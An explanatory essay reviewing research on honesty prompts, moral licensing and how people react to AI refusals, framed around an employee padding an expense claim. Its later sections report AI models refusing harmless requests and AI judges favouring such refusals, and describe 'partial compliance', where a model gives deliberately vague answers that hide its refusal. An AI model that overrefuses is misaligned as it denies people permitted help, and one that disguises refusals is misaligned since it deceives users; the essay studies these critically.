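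False alarms can make the problem worse, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. Human raters agreed with Twitter's algorithm on about 95% of the replies in a test sample. An expense tool that warned about fraud whenever a receipt was missing would be wrong far more often. If one in ten claims without receipts were padded, nine out of ten warnings would go to honest people.

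In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people disliked repeated general statements such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred wording that told them what to do, such as "double-check for accuracy". These are stated preferences and don't show that anyone checked more. The reminder that Bo and colleagues tested, which also told people what to do, worked better than the disclaimer in the medical trial. But that disclaimer also told students to check important information, and the tasks were very different.

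People also need a way to act on a warning. Twitter put the edit and delete buttons in the prompt. The reThink chatbot was busiest at 10 pm, when the Stop It Now helpline had closed. When the warning is about accuracy, a link to the source lets people check the answer. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

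None of these studies changed the timing, the wording and the available action one at a time, so the case for combining them is partly guesswork. It is cheap to try, though. If the assistant isn't sure whether the meal allowance covers tips, it can express doubt about that point and link to the policy, and leave its other answers alone. If the employee enters £60 after mentioning that she paid £38, the warning can appear when she presses "submit":

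"You told me the dinner cost £38. A £60 claim would be false, and the company may treat it as fraud. Shall I change it to £38 and add a note about the lost receipt?"

This appears only when there is a discrepancy, so she won't see it every month, and it makes it easy for her to get back the money she is owed. She may have a good explanation, such as a second bill, so the form should let her explain.

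### Warnings from machines and from people

None of the trials above compared a machine's warning with the same warning from a person. The earlier evidence is mixed. Leib and colleagues found that it made no visible difference whether a person or a machine had written advice about lying, but Maréchal and colleagues found that people cheated less when they reported to a person. A colleague's written warning may therefore work no better than an assistant's, unless the colleague is also there to see what the employee does next.

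In the reThink records, about 80% of people used only the chatbot's buttons. Of the typed conversations that Scanlan and colleagues could examine, the chatbot handled about half badly, and some people swore at it or treated it as a joke. Human staff on the helpline also met hostility. Some callers were angry that the staff couldn't remove the warning, and others called only to waste the staff's time. Scanlan and colleagues recommend letting people switch directly from the chatbot to a live chat with a person. That might keep more of those who want help, but it hasn't been trialled yet.

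## Moral licensing and other ways a message can backfire

Suppose the employee heeds the warning and claims £38 for the dinner, then adds £15 to a taxi fare the following week. Moral licensing means behaving worse after doing something good, as if the good act had earned permission. The taxi claim is an example if the honest dinner claim made her feel entitled to the £15 or made adding it seem harmless, though she might have added it anyway. A company that checked only the dinner claim would count the warning as a success.

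A message can also backfire immediately by annoying people. A company may also blame its message when people cheat, even though the cheating has more to do with how people behave towards machines. These problems have different remedies, so a designer needs some idea of how likely each one is.

### Credits and credentials

Psychologists explain licensing in two ways. In the credits explanation, good acts are like bank deposits that people later spend on bad ones. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares this to buying a carbon offset before doing something that harms the environment. The act does just as much harm, but the offset seems to make up for it. In the same way, the employee knows that the extra £15 is dishonest but feels that her earlier good acts make up for it.

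On the credentials account, the good act changes how the next one looks. The employee has just shown that she is honest, so she sees the £15 as a generous estimate rather than a lie. This should work best when the second act is open to interpretation and resembles the first. An honest dinner claim might make a vague taxi fare look innocent, but it would hardly do the same for stealing a laptop.

The best-known experiments on licensing concerned prejudice. In one, from *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), 132 Princeton students made two hiring decisions. They first chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, with the highest grades and an economics degree from a prestigious university. For some students this applicant was a white woman or a Black man, and for the others a white man. The other four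 applicants were always white men.

After a few filler questions, the students read about a second job. Some imagined hiring a representative to bargain with foremen on building sites, and others imagined hiring a police officer for a small town where the force told racist jokes. Each description gave them a respectable reason to prefer a man or a white person. The students then rated whether the job suited one gender or ethnicity better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant a strong preference for a man or a white person. Those whose star applicant had been a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the others.

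Choosing the best candidate is weak evidence of a person's attitudes, as Monin and Miller acknowledge, yet it seemed to be enough to serve as a credential. In a further experiment, some students received the second task from a different experimenter, so they thought its reader wouldn't know about their first choice. Students with the credential averaged 4.8 with this new audience and 4.9 with the same audience, while students without the credential averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly reassure people about themselves. But only 30 students took part, about ten in each group.

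### Whether licensing is real

Hundreds of papers on licensing followed. In 2015, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies with 7,397 people and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019), Kuper and Bott corrected a similar collection of studies for publication bias with two methods. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which means no licensing. They thought the first figure might still be too high and the second too low.

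Large replications have mostly found little or no licensing. A multi-laboratory project with more than 3,000 participants repeated another of Monin and Miller's experiments, in which participants could first reject sexist statements. It found an effect size of 0.14, compared with 0.87 among men in the original. Xiao and colleagues repeated the star-applicant experiment online with 932 people. Picking a Black applicant had almost no effect on later preferences. People who had been offered a female star applicant later favoured men less than the control group did, which is the reverse of licensing.

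In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) chose studies at random from the literature, to avoid singling out ones they already doubted, and repeated them online with 2.5 times as many people. About three-quarters of the original findings had shown licensing. Of the 25 replication findings, two showed licensing (one only marginally), five showed people staying consistent with their good act, and 18 showed no clear effect.

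The only finding that clearly replicated is also the one most similar to an expense claim. People reported less of their taxable income when they had earned it through a platform with a social purpose. With 25 findings to test, one success could be luck, but this finding deserves another replication more than the hiring scenarios do.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer a different explanation for the failures. They suggest that people license themselves mainly in front of others, because someone who has just made a good impression can behave a little worse without looking bad. Most online participants have no audience. Rotella and colleagues pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 people and found a medium-sized effect when others explicitly observed the participants, and a small effect or none when nobody did.

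This would explain why the early laboratory studies found an effect and the later online studies did not, but the evidence is weak. The estimate for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and after correction for publication bias its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The studies also differed in other ways, so being observed may not have caused the difference. If this explanation were right, Monin and Miller's students should also have lost their licence when the audience changed, but they did not.

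If Rotella and colleagues are right, an assistant should cause less licensing than a colleague would, as long as people don't feel it is watching them. Telling employees that a manager reads the chats might make them more honest in the chat but also more prone to licensing, because they would then have an audience.

### Staying consistent and making up for a bad act

A good act can also lead to another good act. Salespeople and charities have long used the foot-in-the-door technique, in which they make a small request before a larger one. In a 1979 experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Earlier reviews had treated such studies separately from those on licensing, but Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) pooled the two in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*.

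In the table, a positive number means that people behaved worse after a good act, and a negative number means that they behaved better. All effects are in standard deviations. Where there are two corrected figures, they come from different methods.

| Studies | Effect before correction | Effect after correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in general (Blanken and colleagues; Kuper and Bott) | 0.31 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
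| Licensing, bad acts such as cheating (Ferguson and colleagues) | 0.25 | −0.04 or 0.00 |
| Licensing, participants observed (Rotella and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Licensing, participants unobserved (Rotella and colleagues) | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Larger request for help after a small one (Ferguson and colleagues) | −0.44 | −0.47 |

The consistency effect holds up better after correction than the licensing effect does. But the evidence for it comes from studies of requests for help, and agreeing to give blood is not much like resisting the temptation to pad a claim. Outside these foot-in-the-door studies, doing one good act had practically no effect on whether people did another.

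Ferguson and colleagues also found that people tended to do more good after behaving badly, an effect of 0.27 that psychologists call moral cleansing or compensation. The studies that reliably found this effect measured good deeds, such as helping or donating. An employee who regrets last month's dishonest £60 expense claim may therefore buy coffee for her team and still pad her next claim.

Neither account of licensing predicted these results. Under the credentials account, good acts make later doubtful acts look innocent, so licensing should appear when the second act is ambiguous and similar to the first. In the studies that Ferguson and colleagues counted as meeting those conditions, people instead acted slightly consistently with their first act. Under the current credits account, people avoid an obvious wrong of the same kind they have just resisted, because it would look hypocritical.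 Yet the uncorrected average licensing effect in those cases was 0.25. The researchers had treated failing to do good as ambiguous and doing something bad as obvious. When they instead judged ambiguity by whether an act had a possible innocent explanation, none of these averages differed clearly from zero.

### How licensing could arise with an assistant

An employee might obey an honesty prompt on one expense claim and cheat on the next. To test for this, a company would have to show the prompt to randomly chosen employees on the first claim, show it to no one on the second, and check whether those who had seen it padded the second claim more than the others did. Comparing employees who obeyed the prompt with those who ignored it would not work, because those who obeyed were probably more honest to begin with.

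Pe'er and Feldman's study of pledges comes close to such a test. According to Ethical Systems' *Do Honesty Pledges Work?*, participants made repeated decisions in which they could cheat, and a pledge at the start reduced cheating considerably. The effect did not seem to shrink over about two weeks, as it should have if early honesty had licensed later cheating. The Twitter trial points the same way, since people who got prompts were less likely to write many offensive replies over six weeks. However, a pledge can also cover later decisions, while a prompt about a dinner doesn't apply to a later taxi.

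A prompt can still be useful if it causes some licensing. If the prompt takes £5 off the average dinner claim but adds £2 to the next taxi claim, the company still saves £3. A test of the dinner claims alone would show a saving of £5.

Praise for good intentions is another possible cause. The employee writes that she wants to do this properly, the assistant replies that her integrity is admirable, and she enters £45. In the studies that Rotella and colleagues pooled, people who had only stated an intention to do good then behaved worse by 0.53 standard deviations. That figure comes from five effects and isn't corrected for publication bias. People may also look for moral credentials when they need them. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) found that participants who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that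 they weren't racist.

These studies examined people's own statements, not an assistant's compliments. In a direct test, the assistant would respond to the same stated intention with either praise or a neutral "OK", and researchers would compare the amounts people claimed. In the oath experiment, people who had declared "I am an honest person" did not cheat more than people who took no oath, which suggests that the danger is small.

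The employee might also count the assistant's scruples as her own, feeling that she takes honesty seriously because she uses an assistant known for its strict ethics. Bradley-Geist, King and colleagues (2010) reported in *Moral Credentialing by Association* that participants could gain moral credentials from their relationships with members of racial minorities, particularly close relationships they had chosen. People choose their assistants too, but a finding about relationships between people may well not apply to software.

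Testing this would be harder, because an employee may rely on the assistant to catch false claims. If it usually objects to them and says nothing about hers, she may conclude that £45 is acceptable, which would be misplaced trust in the assistant's checking rather than licensing. To separate the two, researchers could have the assistant refuse an unrelated request, such as writing a fake review, and see whether people who saw the refusal then padded their claims more than people who hadn't.

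### Reactance to moralising language

Licensing shows up later, in people who did what a message asked. Reactance, which affects people who resent being told what to do, should show up in the claim the message was about.

The experiments on honesty messages show little sign of backfiring on average. The oath stating that misreporting is forbidden was among the most effective, even though it seems the most likely to provoke resistance. When Engelmann and colleagues labelled one end of the dial "maximize cheating", people moved away from that end. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that oaths stressing guilt or a threat to one's self-image failed to make people more honest, which is different from making them less honest. Advice to be honest didn't noticeably increase lying in the die-roll experiment.

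The replication of the Ten Commandments study may show a small backfire, because people who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved slightly more problems than those who recalled books. But reactance would be an odd explanation, since listing commandments from memory doesn't tell anyone how to behave in the task. The most direct sign of defiance comes from Twitter, where probably fewer than one in a hundred prompted replies became more offensive, and some of those writers may have thought of a stronger insult without meaning to defy the prompt.

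These results come mostly from volunteers in short, anonymous studies, who have little reason to resent the researcher. An employee who hears about integrity every month from software that her employer chose may react differently. Some people may also respond badly even when the average result improves. Suppose a message leads 60 employees to remove £20 of padding each from their claims, but annoys 30 others into adding £20 each. Total claims fall by £600, so the message looks successful even though it made 30 people less honest.

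To identify reactance, researchers would need to compare two messages that give the same facts, one in plain words and one in moral terms, and ask people how angry or pressured they felt. They would also need to find that the people who felt most pressured made more large false claims after the moral version. If the moral version only made people feel angrier or more pressured, it would be unpleasant but not harmful to honesty. Moral language in refusals raises further problems, because a refusal also denies people what they asked for.

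### Behaving worse towards a machine

People may also cheat more with an assistant regardless of what it writes. One proposed reason is moral disengagement, which was also proposed for the vague instructions people gave by turning a dial. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* (Lei, Xie and Peng, 2024) reports a field study and four experiments with imagined scenarios. Customers were more likely to behave unethically towards AI agents in a "servant" role than towards those in a "partner" role, and expected moral disengagement explained the difference. The effect was weaker when the agent was humanlike, when other people could easily see the behaviour, and among customers who saw being moral as an important part of who they were.

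In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026) compared AI agents with human employees. In a pilot study, 94 people read about Sam, who had lost luggage worth £500 and could claim up to £1,500 without proof. On average, they expected Sam to claim £807 from an AI agent and £726 from an employee. In the first main experiment, 128 people imagined that customer service had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a laptop. On a seven-point scale, their intention to keep the money averaged 5.41 when an AI agent had made the mistake and 4.74 when an employee had.

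People also felt less judged by the AI agent, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. But the scenarios also differed in how the agent responded. Alex "responded personally" and apologised for the inconvenience, while the AI agent followed "its automated protocol". Some people may have wanted to be decent to someone who had been nice to them.

The second experiment, with 241 people, varied whether the company would discover the error. The effect explained by customers feeling less judged was strongest when detection was unlikely and the customer cared little about being moral. It was weaker when detection was likely or the customer cared more about being moral, although the evidence for this combined pattern only just reached statistical significance. The size of the overall difference between AI and human agents is also unclear, because the variation reported around the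 averages of 6.56 and 5.87 is larger than a seven-point scale allows.

This experiment doesn't clearly rule out moral disengagement as an explanation, although Espartel and colleagues say it does. The estimated effect through disengagement was 0.12, not far below the 0.16 for feeling less judged, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Ruling out disengagement would conflict with Lei and colleagues' findings, but their study compared two kinds of AI agent, so both explanations could be right.

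The third experiment matters most for message design. Before reading the laptop scenario, half of the 196 participants wrote about a time when they had worried that someone was judging them, and the other half wrote about an ordinary day. The first group did not feel more judged by the AI agent, giving a rating of 1.41 compared with 1.65 for the second. Both groups who dealt with Alex gave ratings above 3. Neither the type of agent nor the writing task made a significant difference to whether participants chose to keep the money or report the mistake.

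These findings all concern imagined purchases. The coin-flip experiment by Maréchal and colleagues offers stronger support, because people earned real money in it and cheated about three times as much with an online form as with a person. A company that replaces its claims desk with an AI assistant and adds an honesty prompt may therefore see more padded claims than before, even if the prompt prevents some.

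### What this means for design

Asking for a specific act has the best support. In the oath experiment, promising to be honest about one particular figure worked better than promises about character. Across the studies they pooled, Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effects of thinking about a concrete good deed and thinking about one's moral character, although some licensing research had suggested that the first licenses bad deeds while the second keeps people consistent. "Enter the amount you paid for the taxi" is therefore a better choice than an appeal to be a person of integrity.

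The evidence on licensing is unsettled, so it is sensible to track people's behavior after the claim that carried the message. The corrected estimates suggest that people who are unobserved are unlikely to undo much of a prompt's benefit later, but the one clear replication concerned income reporting, and employees may well feel observed. An expense system already records later claims, so a company can easily check them for this effect if it chose at random who saw the prompt.

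The case against praising people before they choose is the weakest, because it relies on a few small studies that didn't involve an assistant. But leaving out the praise does no harm. When the employee writes that she wants to be accurate, the assistant can ask for the amount. After she submits the claim, it is safer to confirm only that £38 has gone to finance, because a compliment at that point would still come before her next claim.

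## How much people mind being refused, by a machine or by a person

A refusal gives the employee a more obvious reason to be annoyed than a prompt or warning does, because she doesn't get the £60 claim she asked for. One large study of reactions to refusals uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read replies from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Voters rarely preferred a refusal, and they liked ethics-based refusals least.

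### Votes on nearly 50,000 pairs of replies

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 pairs of replies to single requests. One researcher labelled 3,500 replies by hand, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest. The labels distinguished refusals on ethical grounds, refusals for lack of capability, and replies that did the task but added a disclaimer about ethics or the model's limits. The trained model agreed with the human labels on 88% of test examples.

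The fourth column of figures is calculated from the first two.

| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties | Won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% | – |
| Task done, ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% | 27% |
| Task done, capability disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% | 25% |
| Capability refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
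| Ethics-based refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% | 4% |

Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons. The average win rate is well below 50% because of ties. If 31% of comparisons end in a tie, only the other 69% have a winner, so the average reply wins 34.5% of the time. Ordinary replies did slightly better than that because some were compared with refusals.

The 8% win rate for ethics-based refusals, if anything, overstates their appeal, because it includes pairs in which both models refused. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, ethics-based refusals won only 4% of the time.

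Voters were a little more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the requests that had met with an ethics-based refusal. Refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% on flagged requests, compared with 7% and 55% on the others. Approval may not explain all of this difference, because two models are more likely to both refuse a flagrantly harmful request, leaving no ordinary reply for voters to prefer. Flagged requests did produce more ties (45% compared with 38%).

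Longer ethics-based refusals also did better, with a win rate 9 percentage points higher for each extra standard deviation of length. Relevance, which Pasch measured by how similar the reply was in meaning to the request, had a smaller effect of 1.6 points. For capability refusals, relevance had an effect of 2.5 points and length made no clear difference. People may have preferred longer refusals because they contained an explanation or a useful alternative, or because they looked like more effort, but it isn't possible to tell which from the votes.

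### Whether people mind being blocked or being judged

Pasch offers two explanations for the penalty. A refusal of any kind stops people from getting what they asked for. An ethics-based refusal may also make them feel judged, and so threaten their public self-image.

People mind being refused even when the refusal doesn't judge them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies to general questions about topics like health and law. Some replies were right, some were made up, and most participants also got a few refusals like "I'm unable to answer that question". Average satisfaction with the refusals was between 1.2 and 1.9 on a five-point scale, depending on how many there were and whether they came with a reason. Made-up answers scored roughly a point and a half higher, although the same people rated them as less accurate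 than the right answers. However, the answers had no consequences for the participants, and someone about to act on medical advice might be more satisfied with a refusal.

The evidence that people also mind being judged is weaker. Ethics-based refusals did worse than capability refusals even after Pasch allowed for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the replies. But people got the two kinds of refusal for different requests, and the competing replies probably differed too. When one model refuses because it can't look up today's gold price, the other's answer may be an obvious guess, but when one refuses to tell an offensive joke, the other usually tells it. Voters therefore have more reason to vote against an ethics-based refusal, whether or not they feel judged.

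Pasch's category of ethics-based refusals also includes refusals that give no moral reason. The paper's example is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking. Older models often refused like this. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Many of the refusals that lost so badly in the Arena may therefore have been curt rather than moralising.

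Replies that did the task but added a disclaimer allow a rough check on whether people strongly dislike being judged. Against ordinary replies, those with an ethical disclaimer won 27% of the time and those with a capability disclaimer won 25%. A moral remark therefore seems to have hurt a reply no more than an admission of limits, as long as people got their answer. But a line about the risks of gambling is milder than telling people their request is wrong. Being blocked probably accounts for most of the penalty for refusals, and being judged may add to it.

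Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, objects that Pasch made no causal adjustment. Kireyev used public chat logs in which the same model had, by chance, refused some requests and answered others that were nearly identical, and measured whether people wrote again. In a simple comparison, people using Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. After Kireyev adjusted for the content of the requests, the gap shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so the simple comparison overstated the effect of refusals.

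This objection matters more for the comparison between ethics-based and capability refusals, where the requests differ, than for the Arena win rates, where both replies in a pair answer the same request.

The Arena models were also early, and refusals have changed since. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in at most 4%. In their tests, 39% of refusals also came with some substantive alternative help, which should make being blocked less of a setback. People's reactions may be changing too. In Kireyev's data, a refusal by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 made people 17 points less likely to continue, and one by the January 2024 version 10 points, though different people may have been using the two versions. The Arena's 4% figure is therefore best read as a result about the models of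 that time. People probably still dislike refusals, but how much they dislike them could be quite different today.

### Refusals by chatbots and by human staff

Nobody has run a human equivalent of the Arena, so the comparison with people comes mainly from customer service. In *The rise of chatbots* (Yu, Xiong and Shen, 2022), a set of six studies, customers judged the service less harshly when a chatbot rejected their request than when a human did. In one of the studies, described in CUHK Business School's *AI vs. humans*, two hundred students in southern China received vouchers from a fictitious company and could contact a chatbot or a human representative if they wanted a different gift instead of the default. All of them got the default gift, and those who had dealt with the chatbot were more accepting.

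Yu and colleagues attribute this to people's assumption that a chatbot follows fixed rules. People therefore don't expect it to make an exception for them, whereas a human who says no could perhaps have said yes. For the same reason, customers give a chatbot less credit for granting a request. The chatbot's advantage also disappeared when the agent apologised with emotion, which people found less sincere from a chatbot. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, similarly found that consumers resisted unfavourable treatment less when it came from an AI agent, and gave the agent less credit for favourable treatment.

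These studies predate ChatGPT, and if low expectations caused the leniency, it may disappear as assistants improve. The employee has watched her assistant rewrite a contract and plan a trip, so she knows it could type £60. A refusal from it looks more like a colleague's unwillingness than a ticket machine's limits. Earlier research is consistent with this. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) found that humanlike chatbots left angry customers less satisfied because the chatbots had raised unrealistic expectations.

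Newer results are less favourable to machines. *AI Service Rejection and its Impact on Customer Satisfaction* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people were generally less satisfied when AI rejected their application for a service than when a human did. This contradicts the voucher study, perhaps because of the type of request rather than any change in technology. Swapping a gift is a matter of rules, while applicants may want somebody to consider their particular case. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025) also reports that a machine's answer often feels hollow to customers with complex problems, but Bain is a consultancy, so its report deserves less weight than the experiments.

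People sometimes hold machines to a higher standard than humans. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged it less socially appropriate for a language model acting for a person to offer someone an unfair share of a sum of money than for a human to do so. A large meta-analysis of how customers respond to automated and human agents can't establish whether attitudes have changed, because its data end in 2023, according to Aalborg University Business School.

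None of the customer-service studies above tested a refusal on moral grounds. A company that refuses to exchange a gift isn't accusing the customer of wrongdoing. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents often declined to cheat, but the researchers didn't record how the people instructing them felt about it. The closest evidence comes from Espartel and colleagues, who found that people felt less judged by an AI agent than by an employee. That would make an ethics-based refusal easier to take from an assistant than from someone in the finance department, but some people may object to being lectured by software.

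A reasonable guess is that employees will still forgive an assistant for applying a fixed rule, such as a £50 limit on meals. They may be less forgiving when the assistant clearly could do what they want but objects to it.

### How AI judges rate refusals

Developers can't ask people to vote on every reply, so they often use another model as the judge. This became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models' judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But high overall agreement can hide a large disagreement about refusals, because they make up only about 6% of the Arena replies.

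In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of replies that users had voted on. The table shows how often each kind of reply won, excluding ties.

| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Capability refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethics-based refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Excluding ties, GPT-4o and Llama chose ethics-based refusals two to three times as often as users did. With ties included, these refusals won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. The gap is wider on this measure, almost fourfold for GPT-4o, partly because the models declared far fewer ties. The models rated capability refusals much as users did, so they don't seem to rate refusals in general more highly.

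Pasch suggests that developers have trained these models to decline harmful requests, and that the models therefore treat a refusal as a sign of good behaviour when they judge others. That is plausible, but the study didn't examine the models' training.

If such judges supply the feedback in training, they could teach new models to refuse more than users want, and those models might later serve as judges. Pasch warns that this could entrench one view of responsible behaviour. The problem seems milder than that, because ethics-based refusals still lost more often than they won with both judges. On average, the judges would therefore discourage refusing, but less strongly than users would.

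Whether that is a fault depends on what was refused. A judge should rate a refusal higher when the request is for burglary instructions, but doing the same when the request is for a harmless joke will make models overcautious. Pasch doesn't break down the judges' verdicts by how harmful the request was. Both judges are also old now, and current ones may behave differently.

A company that uses an AI judge to compare two assistants may underestimate how much its employees will dislike the stricter one, so it has to ask employees to find out what they like.

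### Why dislike does not show that a refusal was wrong

Replacing AI judges with user votes would create the opposite problem. Someone who wants a £60 claim will tend to prefer the assistant that writes it, and her employer, who would lose £22, doesn't vote. In the Arena, too, only the person who made the request votes, not anyone the answer might harm. A model trained only to win such votes would learn to help with almost anything. Judging by the ratings Nahar and colleagues collected, it would also learn to make up an answer when it didn't have one.

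Pasch takes no position on how often models should refuse, but points out that some refusals protect children or meet legal obligations. Such refusals can be correct even if most users find them tiresome.

But people's dislike of a refusal is still some evidence that it was a mistake. Seventy percent of the ethics-based refusals in the Arena were responses to requests that the moderation tool hadn't flagged, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters penalized those refusals most, and in many cases they may well have been right. Pattison and colleagues likewise found that models often refuse to help people get around indefensible rules. Many complaints about a particular refusal are a good reason to review it.

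Anyone reviewing a refusal has to consider what the answer would have done and to whom, and should preferably have nothing to gain from that answer. If an employee paid £38 and the assistant refused to put £60 on her expense claim, the card record shows that the refusal was right, however much she resented it. If the assistant refused to write up the £38 because she had lost the receipt, she would have a fair complaint.

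## Wording a refusal

An assistant that is right to refuse the £60 claim still has to decide how to word the refusal. It can tell the employee openly that it won't write the claim, or it can reply vaguely and leave her to notice that it hasn't. If it says no, it can give a reason, blame its own limits or a company rule, criticise her for asking, apologise, or offer to do something else. When researchers asked people to rate several of these options, people most liked a refusal that they could easily mistake for an answer.

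### How people rate different styles

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared brief denials that gave no reason with three other styles, labelled factual, diverting and opinionated. One of its two studies covered requests the model was technically unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests the model's policies ruled out. People found the brief denials more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

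Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, built on that work with 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight replies, or 3,840 in all. For each reply, participants read a question and a motive to imagine having. For example, "What is the best way to gather someone's family history?" came either from a genealogist working for a client or from someone planning blackmail. The replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance, came in five styles:

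- **Direct refusal:** a short no, such as "I can't answer that."
- **Explanation:** a no with a reason.
- **Redirection:** a no with an offer of related information.
- **Partial compliance:** a vague, general answer that did not mention that anything was missing.
- **Full compliance:** a complete answer.

The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the published regression results. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

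| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explanation | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Direct refusals did worst on every measure. They lowered satisfaction by 3.5 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.4, and the pattern was similar for the other ratings. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend partial compliance whenever an assistant can't tell what a person intends.

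The questions in this experiment may have made partial compliance look better than it would elsewhere. They all seemed harmless, and included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" Refusing outright to explain the benefits of a balanced diet is absurd, while a few general remarks are close to what the person wanted. An employee who needs a particular figure on a form would get much less from them.

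Each rating also covered only one reply. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), who studied refusals in mental health support, argue that people experience a refusal as part of a longer search for help. A vague answer may please someone at first but annoy them by their third attempt to get a usable one.

### Whether the person's motive matters

The imagined motive made little difference overall. It explained about 2% of the variation in how helpful people found a reply, and almost none of the variation in the other ratings. On average, people rated full answers 5.8 out of 7 for ethical appropriateness when they had imagined a harmful motive, and 6.1 when they had imagined a harmless one. The answers were not dangerous, so the high ratings are not alarming. For example, an explanation of how vaccines work is of little use to someone writing a speech against them.

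Zheng and colleagues also report that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals than people with a harmless one. Their own figures point the other way. These are the average satisfaction ratings that their regression implies for each combination:

| Reply | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
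| Explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People with a harmful motive were more satisfied with both direct refusals and explanations, by more than half a point. About 240 people rated each combination, so these two differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The contradiction arises because the regression has separate terms for the style, the motive, each combination of the two, and whether the reply suited the motive. The style and motive already determine whether the reply suited the motive, since a refusal always suited a harmful motive and never a harmless one. The regression can't separate these effects, so the individual terms that Zheng and colleagues interpret don't have a clear meaning. The averages don't have this problem, and they match the overall results in the first table.

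The corrected result makes more sense. Chatbot Arena voters were also a little more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. But the participants in Zheng and colleagues' study were playing roles, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in character. Someone playing a blackmailer probably disapproves of blackmail and may think the chatbot was right to refuse. A real blackmailer, or an employee who wants the extra £22, may be less accepting of a refusal.

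### Saying no openly

Partial compliance gets good ratings, but it raises an honesty problem. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and they instructed GPT-4o not to mention any refusal or limitation. They describe the effect as an "illusion of compliance".

Partial compliance seems to have given people the illusion that the chatbot was answering them. When they rated how far it had complied with the request, partial compliance scored only 1.3 points below a full answer, while redirection scored 3.1 points below and a direct refusal 4.2. People also rated these vague replies at least as transparent about what the chatbot had decided to disclose as refusals that gave a reason. The small difference between those two could be chance, but the vague replies concealed that decision and should have scored far lower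 if people had noticed the omission.

People may have liked getting some information, and might have liked it as much if the chatbot had admitted to leaving something out. The experiment can't settle this, because it had no reply that gave the same general information and added a sentence such as "I've left out the specific steps." Redirection came closest, but it typically offered other information, whereas partial compliance discussed the topic itself. The ratings therefore don't show how much admitting the omission would lower them. There is reason to expect some drop, since participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues preferred made-up answers to honest refusals.

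Vague refusals can be defended on the grounds that people use them too, but many people in the experiment apparently didn't recognise them as refusals. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which people give vague answers out of politeness when a plain no would strain a relationship. For example, a colleague who doesn't want to help an employee pad an expense claim might talk vaguely about how finance usually handles these things, and expect the employee to take the hint.

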